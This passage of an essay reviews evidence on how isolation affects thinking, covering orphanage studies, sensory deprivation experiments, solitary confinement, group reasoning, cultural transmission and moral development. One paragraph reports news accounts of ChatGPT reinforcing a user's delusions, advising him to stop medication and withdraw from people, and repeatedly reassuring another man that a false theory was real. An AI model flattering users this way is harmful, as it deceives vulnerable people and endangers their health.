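Mackes and colleagues also found that, in adulthood, total brain volume was 8.57% smaller in the Romanian group than in the British group. Among the 67 Romanian adoptees scanned, each additional month in an institution was associated with a further reduction of 3 cubic centimetres, or 0.27%. This relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for adult height, birth weight, weight at adoption and genetic variants linked to brain size. However, low weight at adoption is only a rough sign of poor nutrition, and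 nobody had recorded what the children ate, so some of the reduction may still be due to malnutrition.

In a mediation analysis, brain volume accounted for about half of the IQ gap. That doesn't show that restoring brain volume would raise IQ, for the same reason that the caregiving result in Bucharest is uncertain. Golm's team also found no significant correlation between time in an institution and any of their test results, so brain volume followed the length of deprivation more closely than test performance did.

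### Who entered the institutions, and who took part later

Random assignment in Bucharest makes the comparison between foster care and usual care fair, but the children who had never lived in an institution were not randomly assigned. They scored 21 IQ points higher than even the foster care group. Some of that gap may come from family differences rather than from the institution, because parents who abandon a baby may differ from other parents in health, poverty or prenatal care.

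Selection is probably a smaller problem when comparing adoptees who spent different lengths of time in Romanian institutions. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that the adoptees entered at an average age of about ten days, usually too early for parents to have noticed a developmental problem. The fall of the regime largely determined when the children left. But many children died in the institutions, by some estimates 40% each winter. If the weakest died first, the children who had been there longest were unusually resilient, and the study may understate the harm.

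All three projects lost participants. The Bucharest researchers had IQ results at 18 for 70% of their original sample, about three-quarters of the adoptees provided data as adults, and only 23% of the Zurich group took the tests in later life. The Zurich people who took the later tests had scored almost the same in infancy as those who did not, 84.5 against 84.9 on a developmental test with an average of about 100. This is reassuring, but some people may have died early or declined to take part because of difficulties that began after infancy. If these people were mostly from the institutional group, the true gap is larger than 0.67.

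The Bucharest participants did much worse than the adoptees. The foster care group's average IQ was 73.5 at 18, while the Romanian adoptees in Britain averaged 90.3 at age 11, according to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* by Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026). The two studies used different tests. The adoptees had also spent an average of only 12.5 months in deprivation and joined well-off families, most of which stayed together. The Bucharest children entered foster care at an average age of 22.6 months and often had to move again. Nobody can tell from these studies how much each difference contributed.

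### Company without much care

Even the worst-off of these children had people around them all the time. They shared rooms with other children, and adults fed and changed them. They were much less isolated than Harlow's monkeys or the Czech twins, yet many had lasting difficulties. To develop normally, human infants evidently need an adult who responds to them, not just other people nearby.

It is less clear whether that adult has to be attached to the child. Sand and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Barbara Tizard and Judith Rees of children who had spent their first two to four years in a different kind of institution. The staff fed the children well and gave them plenty of mental stimulation, but were told not to form close relationships with individual children. The children's IQs were in the normal range. In Bucharest, attachment security accounted for 71% of the gain in IQ. If that figure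 means that attachment itself raises intelligence, it is hard to reconcile with Tizard and Rees's result. More likely, securely attached children in Bucharest also had adults who talked and played with them more, and this stimulation raised their IQ. Tizard and Rees did not assign children at random either, so their result is only suggestive.

If stimulation is what matters for intelligence, a child might get some of it from something other than a devoted parent. But in the institutions Tizard and Rees studied, people still provided the stimulation, and a normal IQ does not show that the children's relationships with others also developed normally.

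## Adults cut off from other people

Adults who become isolated have already developed the abilities that the orphanage children were still forming, but they may lose them. Isolation could make adults worse at thinking, make them miserable without any loss of ability, or make it harder for them to tell what is real. Studies often report these effects together, although one can occur without the others.

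Isolated adults rarely lose only company. Volunteers in the most extreme experiments also lost most sights, sounds and movement, while Wiles in his attic gave up very little.

### The McGill experiments

In 1951 the psychologist Donald Hebb, of McGill University in Montreal, began to study the effects of monotony. Zubek (1972), in *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*, explains that the aim was to understand brainwashing, a term from the Korean War, and lapses of attention in people who watch radar screens.

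*Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) describes a typical isolation experiment. Students earned $20 a day for lying on a bed in a small cubicle for up to five or six days. A translucent mask let in light but no shapes, stiff cardboard cuffs limited touch, and the hum of fans covered other sounds. The students were not completely alone, because they could speak to the experimenters through a microphone.

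According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, many of the students tried to think about their studies and failed. Some saw things that were not there, such as a procession of squirrels with sacks on their backs. The visions stopped when the students left, but headaches and clumsy handwriting could last for a day. They did worse than usual on anagrams and number problems but could repeat strings of digits as well as before. They also became more inclined to believe in ghosts and clairvoyance after hearing arguments for them, and this effect remained two weeks later.

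Shapeless light probably did more than solitude to cause the visions. Nine of Doane's 13 isolated students had them, but so did two of four others who wore only the mask and were free to walk about, talk and listen to the radio. One of those two had his first vision on a walk outdoors. When Doane put five hallucinating students in complete darkness, the visions grew more vivid for a few minutes, then disappeared within two hours in three cases and faded greatly in the other two.

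Most people who saw things had not lost contact with reality. Zubek reports a later experiment in which 71 people spent three days in the dark. The share who hallucinated was 74% if seeing any lights, patterns or objects counted, 23% if the person also had to be unable to control the image, and 2% if the image also had to seem real, at least at first. The McGill students had also reported bending walls and swelling objects when they took off the mask, but other laboratories could not reproduce this, even after 14 days.

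### Four days in a dark room

The US Army paid for a much larger experiment, which Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) report in *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*. They recruited soldiers who had just finished training and chose 176 of the 401 volunteers at random to spend four days alone in dark, soundproof cubicles, each with a bed, a toilet and a refrigerator. The control group lived normally nearby. Of the isolated soldiers, 65 (37%) asked to leave early, mostly because of boredom and restlessness.

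After about three days, the soldiers who were still in the cubicles took five short tests by ear. They did worse than the control group at thinking of words that began with a given letter and at counting down from 100 by sevens. They did about as well at mental arithmetic and at working out how to make change, and better at remembering digits. They also stayed more alert in a test with 12 tones several minutes apart, responding slowly to an average of 3.1 tones, compared with 6.7 for control soldiers who took the test in the dark.

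Some of the damage may have come from taking the tests in the dark rather than from isolation. The control soldiers took the five tests in lighted rooms, and soldiers had done better at the subtraction test in the light than in the dark before the experiment began. However, the men who found isolation hardest had left before the tests, so the results may understate its effects. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a 2026 review, associates reduced stimulation with a rapid decline in cognitive functioning, but these soldiers' results were much more mixed.

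The isolated soldiers reported far more trouble concentrating than the control group did. But among the isolated men, those who reported the most trouble tended to score highest on word fluency and subtraction, so the men's own reports were a poor guide to how well they could think. Myers and colleagues suggest that the men who reported more trouble were trying harder and so noticed the difficulty more.

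A few soldiers seem to have lost some contact with reality. Some were convinced the experimenters had flashed pictures on the walls, and others thought someone was hiding in the room. Isolation also made the less intelligent soldiers easier to influence with propaganda. This is more worrying for reliability than a lower score on a subtraction test, because a person may still solve problems well but accept bad arguments more readily.

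### Separating solitude from monotony

Neither experiment could show how much of the harm came from lacking company. Zubek's laboratory at the University of Manitoba tried to find out in 1969. One group spent a week in a small chamber with books, a radio, a television and visitors at fixed hours. Another spent a week there without visitors, and had recorded music and hundreds of photographic slides instead of the radio and television. The researchers compared both groups with people who had spent a week without patterned sights and sounds.

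The loss of thinking ability came almost entirely from the lack of varied sights and sounds. Confinement and social isolation contributed almost nothing. Restlessness, muddled thoughts and odd experiences occurred even in the group with visitors, though isolation made them more frequent. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, physical exercises during a week of monotony prevented nearly all the usual impairment, although exercise is no substitute for company in general. A week is too short to reveal a decline that takes months.

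People's expectations may also have produced some of the effects. Orne and Scheibe (1964) put students in an ordinary, well-lit room for a few hours. Some of the students first signed a release form and saw an emergency alarm button. *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* (Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill, 1991) summarises the study as showing that such cues alone could produce the supposed effects of sensory deprivation. Expectations cannot explain everything, since the first McGill students did not know that they might hallucinate squirrels.

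Later sensory deprivation experiments were shorter and gentler. Daniel, Lovatt and Mason (2014), in *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation*, tested 36 people in a secluded office and then without light or sound. Perceptual distortions increased slightly in the office and more in the dark, especially in people already prone to hallucinations.

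Some people find a lack of stimulation pleasant. In *The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy* (2018), anxious people floated in a pool for 90 minutes and rated it 32 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 22 for watching a film. In *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* (2024), anxious or depressed people assigned to six weekly floats attended 85% of them. But they knew that each session would end within an hour or so, which greatly limits how far they can be compared with prisoners.

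### Solitary confinement

Prisoners in solitary confinement usually have light, noise and something to read, and they exchange a few words with guards. But their isolation can last for years, and they did not choose it.

In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 prisoners in solitary confinement in Massachusetts. Many had panic attacks, could not concentrate or found ordinary sounds unbearable, and some had hallucinations. The prisoners were suing the prison over their conditions, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. The psychologist Craig Haney avoided this problem by interviewing 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, in California. In his results, published in 2003, 84% reported confused thinking and 41% hallucinations.

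These figures are alarming, but Haney had not interviewed the men before their isolation, and prisons often isolate people who are already disturbed. The evidence about the prisoners' thinking also comes mostly from their own reports. The Army experiment is a reason to hesitate before measuring lost ability by reports of confused thinking, which are much better evidence of distress.

*One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation*, by O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, followed prisoners in Colorado for a year. Administrative segregation is the official name for a form of solitary confinement in which the prisoners spent about 23 hours a day in their cells. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Study Raises Questions About Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2012), the researchers assessed 247 men, and most did not decline in mental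 health over the year. The researchers had expected a decline. Men in segregation improved slightly at first and then stayed about the same, as did prisoners in ordinary units.

Critics quickly attacked the method. The National Institute of Corrections' *The Effects of Solitary Confinement* summarises a commentary that raised doubts about whether solitary confinement had already harmed the men before the study began, and whether the groups were really separate. Both doubts are serious. Many of the men had waited in punishment cells before their first assessment, so harm in the first weeks would have raised their starting scores and hidden any decline. Some men in the comparison group also spent time in isolation. One critic quoted in Solitary Watch's *Controversial Colorado Study Shows Prisoners "Improve" in Solitary Confinement* called the approach fatally flawed, but Jamie Fellner of Human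 Rights Watch, a well-known opponent of isolation, defended the study as serious research.

The Colorado study is fairly good evidence that most men do not get steadily worse during a year in such conditions. It is much weaker evidence about the first weeks or about the minority who deteriorate. That minority may be in great danger. In a 2014 study of New York City's jails, Fatos Kaba and colleagues found that only 7% of jail stays included solitary confinement, but the people in this group committed 53% of all acts of self-harm. Some may have hurt themselves to get moved out, but that would still show how badly they wanted to leave.

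### Polar stations and simulated space flights

People who spend the winter in Antarctica see only the same few people for months. In 2019 Alexander Stahn and colleagues reported on nine people who had spent 14 months at the German station Neumayer III. Brain scans before and after showed that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps to form new memories, had shrunk by about 7% compared with that of nine people who stayed at home. Crew members whose dentate gyrus shrank more improved less with practice on tests of attention and spatial thinking.

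The hippocampus is important for memory, so this looks like one way isolation could damage ability. But the crew also spent months in darkness and monotonous surroundings, and the study cannot separate the effects of these conditions from the effects of lacking other people. Nine people are also too few for a precise estimate. They remained able to run the station.

Crew members also react to isolation very differently. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow, ending in November 2011. Mathias Basner and colleagues found that one man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and that the two most stressed and exhausted men accounted for 85% of the reported conflicts. All six completed the mission. The crew reported conflicts with mission control about five times as often as conflicts with each other.

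### People who chose to be alone

Christopher Knight walked into the woods of Maine in 1986, when he was 20, and lived there in a hidden camp until the police caught him in 2013. In *The Stranger in the Woods* (2017), the journalist Michael Finkel reports Knight's claim that he spoke to another person only once in that time, to say "hi" to a hiker. Knight could still talk, reason and remember. When the police asked how long he had been there, he worked it out from the date of the Chernobyl disaster.

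Christopher Knight stayed in contact with culture through radios and the many books he read. He stole these, along with his food, in about a thousand burglaries. He told the journalist Michael Finkel that he was ashamed of stealing, so he seems to have kept his sense of right and wrong without always acting on it. The thefts don't show that solitude weakened his conscience, because he had no other plan for getting through a Maine winter.

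In 1968 nine men entered a race to sail alone around the world without stopping. Robin Knox-Johnston won after more than ten months at sea, and a psychiatrist who examined him before and after found him "distressingly normal" both times. Donald Crowhurst, in the same race, stayed in the Atlantic and radioed false positions. His logbooks end with some 25,000 words of increasingly strange philosophy, and he came to believe he could leave his body by an effort of will. He almost certainly drowned himself in July 1969.

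Crowhurst's reasoning failed in the way one would fear when nobody corrects a person's thinking. But he was also facing bankruptcy and public disgrace, and Knox-Johnston spent longer alone without a similar collapse. Solitude probably helped Crowhurst's ideas grow, since a companion might have objected to them, but it was not enough to produce them.

Caves remove daylight and clocks as well as people. When the French geologist Michel Siffre left a cave in 1962 after two months, he thought it was 20 August, but it was 14 September. During a six-month stay in a Texas cave in 1972, he became so depressed that he considered suicide. But Beatriz Flamini, a Spanish climber who spent 500 days in a cave until April 2023, read 60 books there and said she had not wanted to leave. She guessed that about 160 days had passed. A watch would have kept both of them from losing track of time.

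All of these people volunteered, and many expected to enjoy being alone. Their cases show that some adults can stay competent in solitude for months or decades, but they don't show how many could.

### Loneliness and dementia

Adults are more often isolated by living alone, or by feeling lonely among other people, than by being in a cave or prison. This isolation may last much longer than any experiment. Researchers distinguish social isolation, which is having few contacts, from loneliness, which is the feeling of having too few or the wrong kind.

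In 2024, Martina Luchetti and colleagues combined studies that had followed more than 600,000 people over time. Lonely people were about 31% more likely to develop dementia. If 10 in 100 people who are not lonely develop it, about 13 in 100 lonely people would. The association weakened but did not disappear when the researchers accounted for depression and social isolation. In the same year, a Lancet commission on dementia estimated that the risk was about 60% higher for socially isolated people.

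These figures do not show that lack of company causes dementia, because dementia can also cause isolation. The brain changes behind it begin a decade or more before diagnosis, and a person who can no longer follow a conversation may stop going out. Long studies reduce this problem by measuring social contact years before diagnosis. Andrew Sommerlad and colleagues (2019) used records of more than 10,000 British civil servants and found that people who saw friends almost daily at 60 were 12% less likely to develop dementia than those who saw one or two friends every few months. Contact at 50 is a better test because it is measured longer before any diagnosis. The association at that age was similar in size but not statistically significant.

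Genetic studies offer another check on whether loneliness causes dementia. Some people inherit variants that make loneliness slightly more likely, and early dementia cannot have given them those variants. If loneliness does cause dementia, people with more of these variants should develop it more often. But many of the same variants also make depression more likely, so a positive result could be due to depression instead.

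Hiroko Dodge and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by running an experiment. Their trial, I-CONECT, randomly assigned 186 isolated Americans aged 75 or over to have either half-hour video conversations with trained staff four times a week or only a short weekly telephone call. After six months, the conversation group scored 1.75 points higher on a 30-point test of general cognitive ability. The gain is modest, and nobody knows whether it delays dementia, but the trial is direct evidence that regular conversation can help maintain an old person's abilities. As with the orphanage children, the benefit may have come from mental stimulation rather than from company itself.

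### Company that only agrees

In 2025 newspapers began to report on people who had come to believe strange things during long conversations with chatbots. The New York Times described Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT whether the world might be a simulation. ChatGPT encouraged the idea and advised him to stop taking his medication and have as little to do with other people as possible. The newspaper also described Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours in three weeks discussing with ChatGPT what he thought was a revolutionary mathematical theory. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He gave up the belief only after Google's Gemini told him the theory was almost certainly not real. Such reports cannot show how often this happens, or whether these men would have developed false beliefs anyway. Brooks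 was not isolated in the usual sense, and some of the friends he told were excited about the theory too. Both men could talk to ChatGPT at any hour, but for weeks it gave them no independent check on their beliefs.

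## Reasoning and invention, alone and in groups

Allan Brooks had plenty of company while he worked on his mathematical theory, but it rarely argued with him. He most needed argument, according to one well-known account of reasoning. *Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) proposes that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade each other and to judge each other's arguments. Reasoning here means consciously weighing the reasons for a conclusion, which is only a small part of thinking.

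### Why a lone reasoner might defend a bad idea

Their theory starts from the risks of communication.

1. People benefit from what others tell them only if others do not mislead them too often. So listeners check whether a speaker is trustworthy and whether a claim fits what they already believe.
2. A speaker whom the listener does not fully trust can offer an argument instead, starting from premises that the listener accepts.
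3. The speaker wants to convince, so she looks for reasons on her own side and stops when she finds one that seems good enough.
4. The listener wants to avoid being fooled, so he examines those reasons more strictly.
5. When people disagree, each idea therefore gets both a defender and a critic. A person alone mostly does the defender's job, and tends to grow more confident in whatever she thought first.

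Psychologists usually regard confirmation bias, the one-sided search for support for one's own opinions, as a defect. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved for arguing, so they expect it to be biased in this way. They point out that people rarely anticipate objections when they explain their own opinions, whereas nearly all the mock jurors in one experiment could find objections to a verdict that was not theirs.

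In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues tested whether people judge other people's arguments more critically than their own. They asked people to justify their answers to some logic problems, then showed them one of their own justifications as if it came from someone else. About half the participants noticed the trick. Of those who did not, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad. They had evidently been able to criticise the argument when they gave it, but did so only when they thought it was someone else's.

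These results describe how people reason now but don't establish why reasoning evolved. Jonathan Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that it may have evolved for argument but thinks people then used it for private reflection and decisions. A solitary thinker can also imagine an opponent, as Vygotsky's account of inner speech would suggest, though that opponent can draw only on what the thinker knows. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes similar debates inside AI reasoning models.

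### Four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a puzzle that most people get wrong. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

| Visible side | Could the hidden side break the rule? |
|---|---|
| E | Yes, if it is an odd number |
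| K | No, because the rule does not mention consonants |
| 4 | No, because either a vowel or a consonant is allowed |
| 7 | Yes, if it is a vowel |

The answer is E and 7. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4, the cards the rule seems to mention.

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 143 American students. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% solved it. The rest worked in 20 groups of five or six, and 15 groups (75%) solved it. The success rate was 70% for groups that began with discussion and 80% for groups whose members first answered alone.

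Discussion seems to have helped the groups do better than their best members would have done alone. If 10% of individuals can solve the puzzle, the chance that all five members of a group would fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A group that always did as well as its best member would therefore succeed 41% of the time, and a group of six would succeed 47% of the time. Even at 47%, 15 or more successes in 20 groups would happen only about once in 100 experiments. Perhaps one student saw that the 4 was irrelevant, and another saw that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule.

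Even matching its best member is an achievement for a group. If a group of five simply voted, it would be right only if at least three members were, which would happen less than 1% of the time. Mercier and Sperber report that in transcripts most people change their minds only after someone has thoroughly convinced them, so the correct member does not win just by seeming clever. Extra motivation is also unlikely to explain the result, because paying people does not usually improve their reasoning.

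Later studies found smaller effects. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites one in which 9% of individuals and 50% of groups solved the puzzle, and a Japanese one in which 20% of individuals and 63% of groups did. If 20% of individuals can solve it, about 59% of four-person groups and 67% of five-person groups should include someone who can. If the Japanese groups were about that size, discussion may have done no more than let that person persuade the others.

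People can benefit from one another without cooperating. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion with competitive auctions, and participants learned as much as in ordinary groups. They attribute this to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs. A solitary reasoner could get feedback from the physical world, as Wittgenstein's diarist did from the manometer, but would have no one to pool information with.

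### When groups do worse

When everyone in a group already agrees, discussion can push them further in the same direction, an effect psychologists call group polarisation. Each member hears new arguments for the shared view, and nobody has a reason to examine them. Mercier and Sperber argue that this fits their theory, on which people reason better when someone disagrees with them, since groups whose members disagree often become more moderate.

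Massolo and colleagues found a similar weakness in logic problems. They asked 239 Argentinian students, alone or in small groups, whether conclusions followed from their premises. One problem stated that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and concluded that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is obviously true, but it does not follow, because the premises would allow every writer to be a famous woman. On the two problems of this type, individuals averaged 1.22 correct answers and groups averaged 0.99. Groups did better than individuals on valid arguments. The statistical test counted each group member separately, although each group gave a joint answer, so both differences are less certain than they look.

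A group member who has the right answer does not always persuade the others. *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) found that when just one member had answered correctly before the discussion, the group gave the right answer only 27% of the time on factual problems and 41% of the time on problems about abortion. It may be easier to show someone why the 7 matters than to show that a believable conclusion does not follow from its premises.

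Groups can also silence a person who is right. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. They almost never made a mistake alone, but they repeated a wrong answer about a third of the time when several actors had all given it aloud first. A single ally who gave the right answer cut these errors by about three-quarters.

Working alone first is often better for producing ideas. In brainstorming, each person contributes fewer ideas as the group grows. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that a major cause is having to wait while others speak. Moshman grants that groups can be less rational than their members, and thinks good discussion depends on respect for reasons and for people.

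### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported the same pattern in groups. They gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five, and a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. This factor, which they called collective intelligence, correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and somewhat more with their ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

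If this is right, cognitive empathy helps people think well together. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found in three studies of 312 people that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and that skill at reading eyes had no effect on the general factor. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the earlier data in the same year and doubted that a general factor existed. In 2021 Woolley's team combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which the way members worked together predicted better than their individual skill did.

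The dispute is about what makes one group better than another. Even if Woolley is right, a person with poor cognitive empathy might be a bad teammate but still reason well alone.

### Apes, toddlers and learned ways of thinking

Discussion can improve an answer within minutes, but most human techniques took many generations to develop. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested whether humans are cleverer than other apes in general or mainly better at learning from others. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half.

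| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical: space, quantity, cause and effect | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social: copying a solution, communicating, following attention | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children knew no more about the physical world than chimpanzees did, but they were far better at learning from people. This fits the idea that human ability develops from what people learn from each other. However, a human ran the social tests, which put the apes at a disadvantage, and the children had a parent nearby. The children had also had more than two years of human company, so their scores do not show what an isolated child could do.

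In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further, arguing that children learn from others some of the abilities they think with, including imitation and theory of mind. Genes supply what she calls a starter kit, which includes attention to faces and voices, greater social tolerance, and powerful general learning and memory. She compares learned abilities such as imitation to reading. Skilled readers have a brain region that responds especially to written words, but writing is too recent for that region to have evolved for it.

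The deaf children who learned to sign late were slow to understand false beliefs, which is good evidence for Heyes's view of theory of mind. The experiments in which infants seem to anticipate where a mistaken person will search are evidence against it, if the results hold up. On her account, Tomasello's island child would lack some of the tools of thought as well as knowledge. Bolotta and Dumas (2022), in *Social Neuro AI*, draw on Heyes to argue that AI research has neglected social learning. But if children learn an ability rather than inherit it, a mind might be able to learn it in some other way.

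### How many people it takes to keep a skill

If people depend on inherited techniques, the number of people who share them may matter. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) models this for a skill such as making fishing nets, where N is the number of people in the pool of learners and teachers.

1. Every learner copies the most skilled person, but most copies are worse than the original. The most common result falls short by an amount a, and b measures how much the copies vary.
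2. A few copies turn out much better than the rest, through luck or experiment. This raises the average copy by 0.577b, so it falls short of the original by a − 0.577b. (The number 0.577 comes from the particular probability curve that Henrich uses.)
3. In a population of N people, the most skilled person is better than the average person by about b ln N.
4. The average skill therefore changes in each generation by −a + b(0.577 + ln N).

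The skill improves if this sum is positive, which requires N to be greater than e^(a/b − 0.577). The threshold is about 616 people for a skill with a/b = 7 and about 1,674 for a harder one with a/b = 8. A population of 800 would slowly improve the first skill and lose the second.

When N = 1, ln N is zero, and the change is −a + 0.577b. If a = 7 and b = 1, the skill falls by 6.4 units in a single generation. A skill would improve only if a/b were below 0.577, meaning it was so easy that pupils did better than their teacher on average. N = 1 describes a learner with only one person to copy, and the losses occur when a skill passes from one person to another. The model therefore predicts that nets would get worse if a castaway taught one child, who later taught another, but not that the castaway would forget how to make them.

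A lone person can also improve by practice. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), 543 students made paper planes. Those who made eight planes by themselves increased their flight distance by 1.38 metres. In other conditions, each student made one plane after seeing those of the previous "generation". Over eight generations, the distance rose by 1.21 metres when students saw one earlier plane, but did not rise when they saw two or four. Students who saw more planes copied less accurately, perhaps because they could not keep all the designs in mind. The comparison with the lone students is not quite fair, because they had far more practice. Other experiments have found that larger groups help when learners can pick out the best example and ignore the rest.

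### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed the model to explain the history of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds. At one site, Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools disappeared. Henrich estimates that the island had about 800 people who could learn and pass on a given craft. He assumes that they were as intelligent as anyone else but too few to keep the hardest skills.

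Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the evidence. They argue that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents rather than from the best craftsman on the island. If children learn only from their parents, population size makes no difference. A shrinking population could also practise more, or carry on with slightly worse nets. Henrich had already considered learning from parents. In his equations, even a little copying of the best person leaves the threshold where it was and only slows the change. Vaesen himself had found in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that the model largely held under more cautious assumptions. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes showed in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (2014) that the result also depends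 on how complexity is defined. Population size matters much less if a complex tool is one whose parts depend on each other, rather than one that is hard to copy.

The archaeological evidence is more damaging. Fay and colleagues cite a review that found Tasmanians went on to make stone tools, clothes and canoes more complex than the bone tools they had lost. Henrich also thought the islanders had given up fishing, but he acknowledged a suggestion that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to Vaesen's team in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, but left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

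Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and complex tools. Studies of hunter-gatherers have generally not found this pattern. Henrich and colleagues answer that those studies counted only the members of each group, whereas the theory is about everyone who exchanges information, including neighbouring groups. Their answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test.

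The Inughuit of northern Greenland are a clearer case. They numbered a few hundred at most when an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older people, and the survivors lost the use of kayaks and of bows and arrows. They took them up again in the 1860s, after migrants from Baffin Island showed them how. The survivors had each other's company throughout, but it could not replace the older people's knowledge.

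### Wiles and his reviewer

Unlike the Tasmanians, Andrew Wiles had access to the written work of thousands of mathematicians while he worked in his attic, but he had no one to criticize his own. Early in 1993, after more than six years of working in secret, he told Nick Katz, a colleague at Princeton, because he wanted someone to check part of the argument. To avoid suspicion, Wiles presented it as a course for graduate students. The students did not know what the calculations were for and gradually stopped coming. Katz, the only one left, followed the lectures to the end and did not notice the mistake.

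Katz found the gap that summer as a reviewer, when his job was to understand every line. He emailed Wiles whenever he could not see why a step followed. Wiles answered these questions easily until August, when his answers to one of them did not satisfy Katz. At first Wiles thought the gap was minor. The difference between spring and summer fits Mercier and Sperber's theory fairly well, since Katz was no cleverer in August but was now reading as a critic.

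The theory explains less about the repair. On 19 September 1994, while trying to work out exactly why his method had failed, Wiles realised that it supplied what he needed to complete a different approach he had abandoned three years before.

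## Whether moral judgement and moral conduct need empathy

Wiles could repair his proof without caring about anyone's welfare. Moral competence seems different, and many people would say it depends on empathy. This could mean that a child needs empathy to develop a sense of right and wrong, that an adult needs it to judge whether a particular act is wrong, or that people who judge well still need it to act on their judgements. If only the claim about childhood is true, an adult who lost all empathy could still judge and act well.

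The answers may also differ for affective empathy, cognitive empathy and empathic concern.

### Sympathy and duty

The Scottish philosopher David Hume based moral judgement on something close to affective empathy, which he called sympathy. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that when a woman sees a man wince, she forms an idea of his pain, which becomes so vivid that she begins to feel pain herself. Her disapproval of the person who hurt him comes from this shared feeling. Hume knew that people feel more for a neighbour than for a stranger. He thought that when they judge someone's character, they correct for this by considering how it affects the people around that person, although their feelings do not always change to match.

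Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people approve of someone's reaction if they would feel the same in that situation, and that they judge themselves by imagining how an impartial spectator would see them. He thought people learn to do this by living with others. He wrote that a person who grew up in solitude could no more think about the merit of his own conduct than about the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror.

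Sentimentalists such as Hume and Smith hold that moral judgements rest on feelings, while rationalists hold that they rest on reason. The best-known rationalist, Immanuel Kant, imagined a philanthropist whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for other people. He still helps those in need, now only because it is his duty, and Kant says his help has genuine moral worth for the first time. Kant assumed that a person can act well without feeling for anyone, but he did not investigate whether real people can.

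### How a child might learn from someone else's tears

Martin Hoffman's *Empathy and Moral Development* (2000) describes how empathy could produce a conscience. Newborns cry when they hear other babies cry. At about one, children try to comfort others but tend to offer what would comfort themselves. One boy led a crying friend to his own mother, although the friend's mother was there too. When a child later hurts a playmate, a parent may point out that he made the playmate cry. The child already feels some of the playmate's distress, and knowing that he caused it turns that feeling into guilt. After many such episodes, just thinking about hurting someone makes him feel some guilt.

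Children tend to be more considerate when their parents often explain the effects of the children's actions than when their parents rely on force. But parents may also find it easier to reason with a child who is already considerate.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed a simpler process, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism.

1. In some species, an animal that is losing a fight makes a submissive display. A dog may bare its throat, for example, and its attacker then stops.
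2. Humans have a similar reflex. Signs of distress, such as tears, make an aggressor feel bad and draw back.
3. A child who hits others sees their distress again and again, until the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant in itself.
4. The child comes to regard hitting as wrong whatever the rules say. Talking in class upsets nobody in this way, so it seems wrong only because there is a rule against it.

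The child does not need cognitive empathy for this, because he does not have to work out what the victim is thinking. Strictly, he may not need affective empathy either, since his bad feeling does not have to resemble the victim's. But he does need other people, because he has to see their distress.

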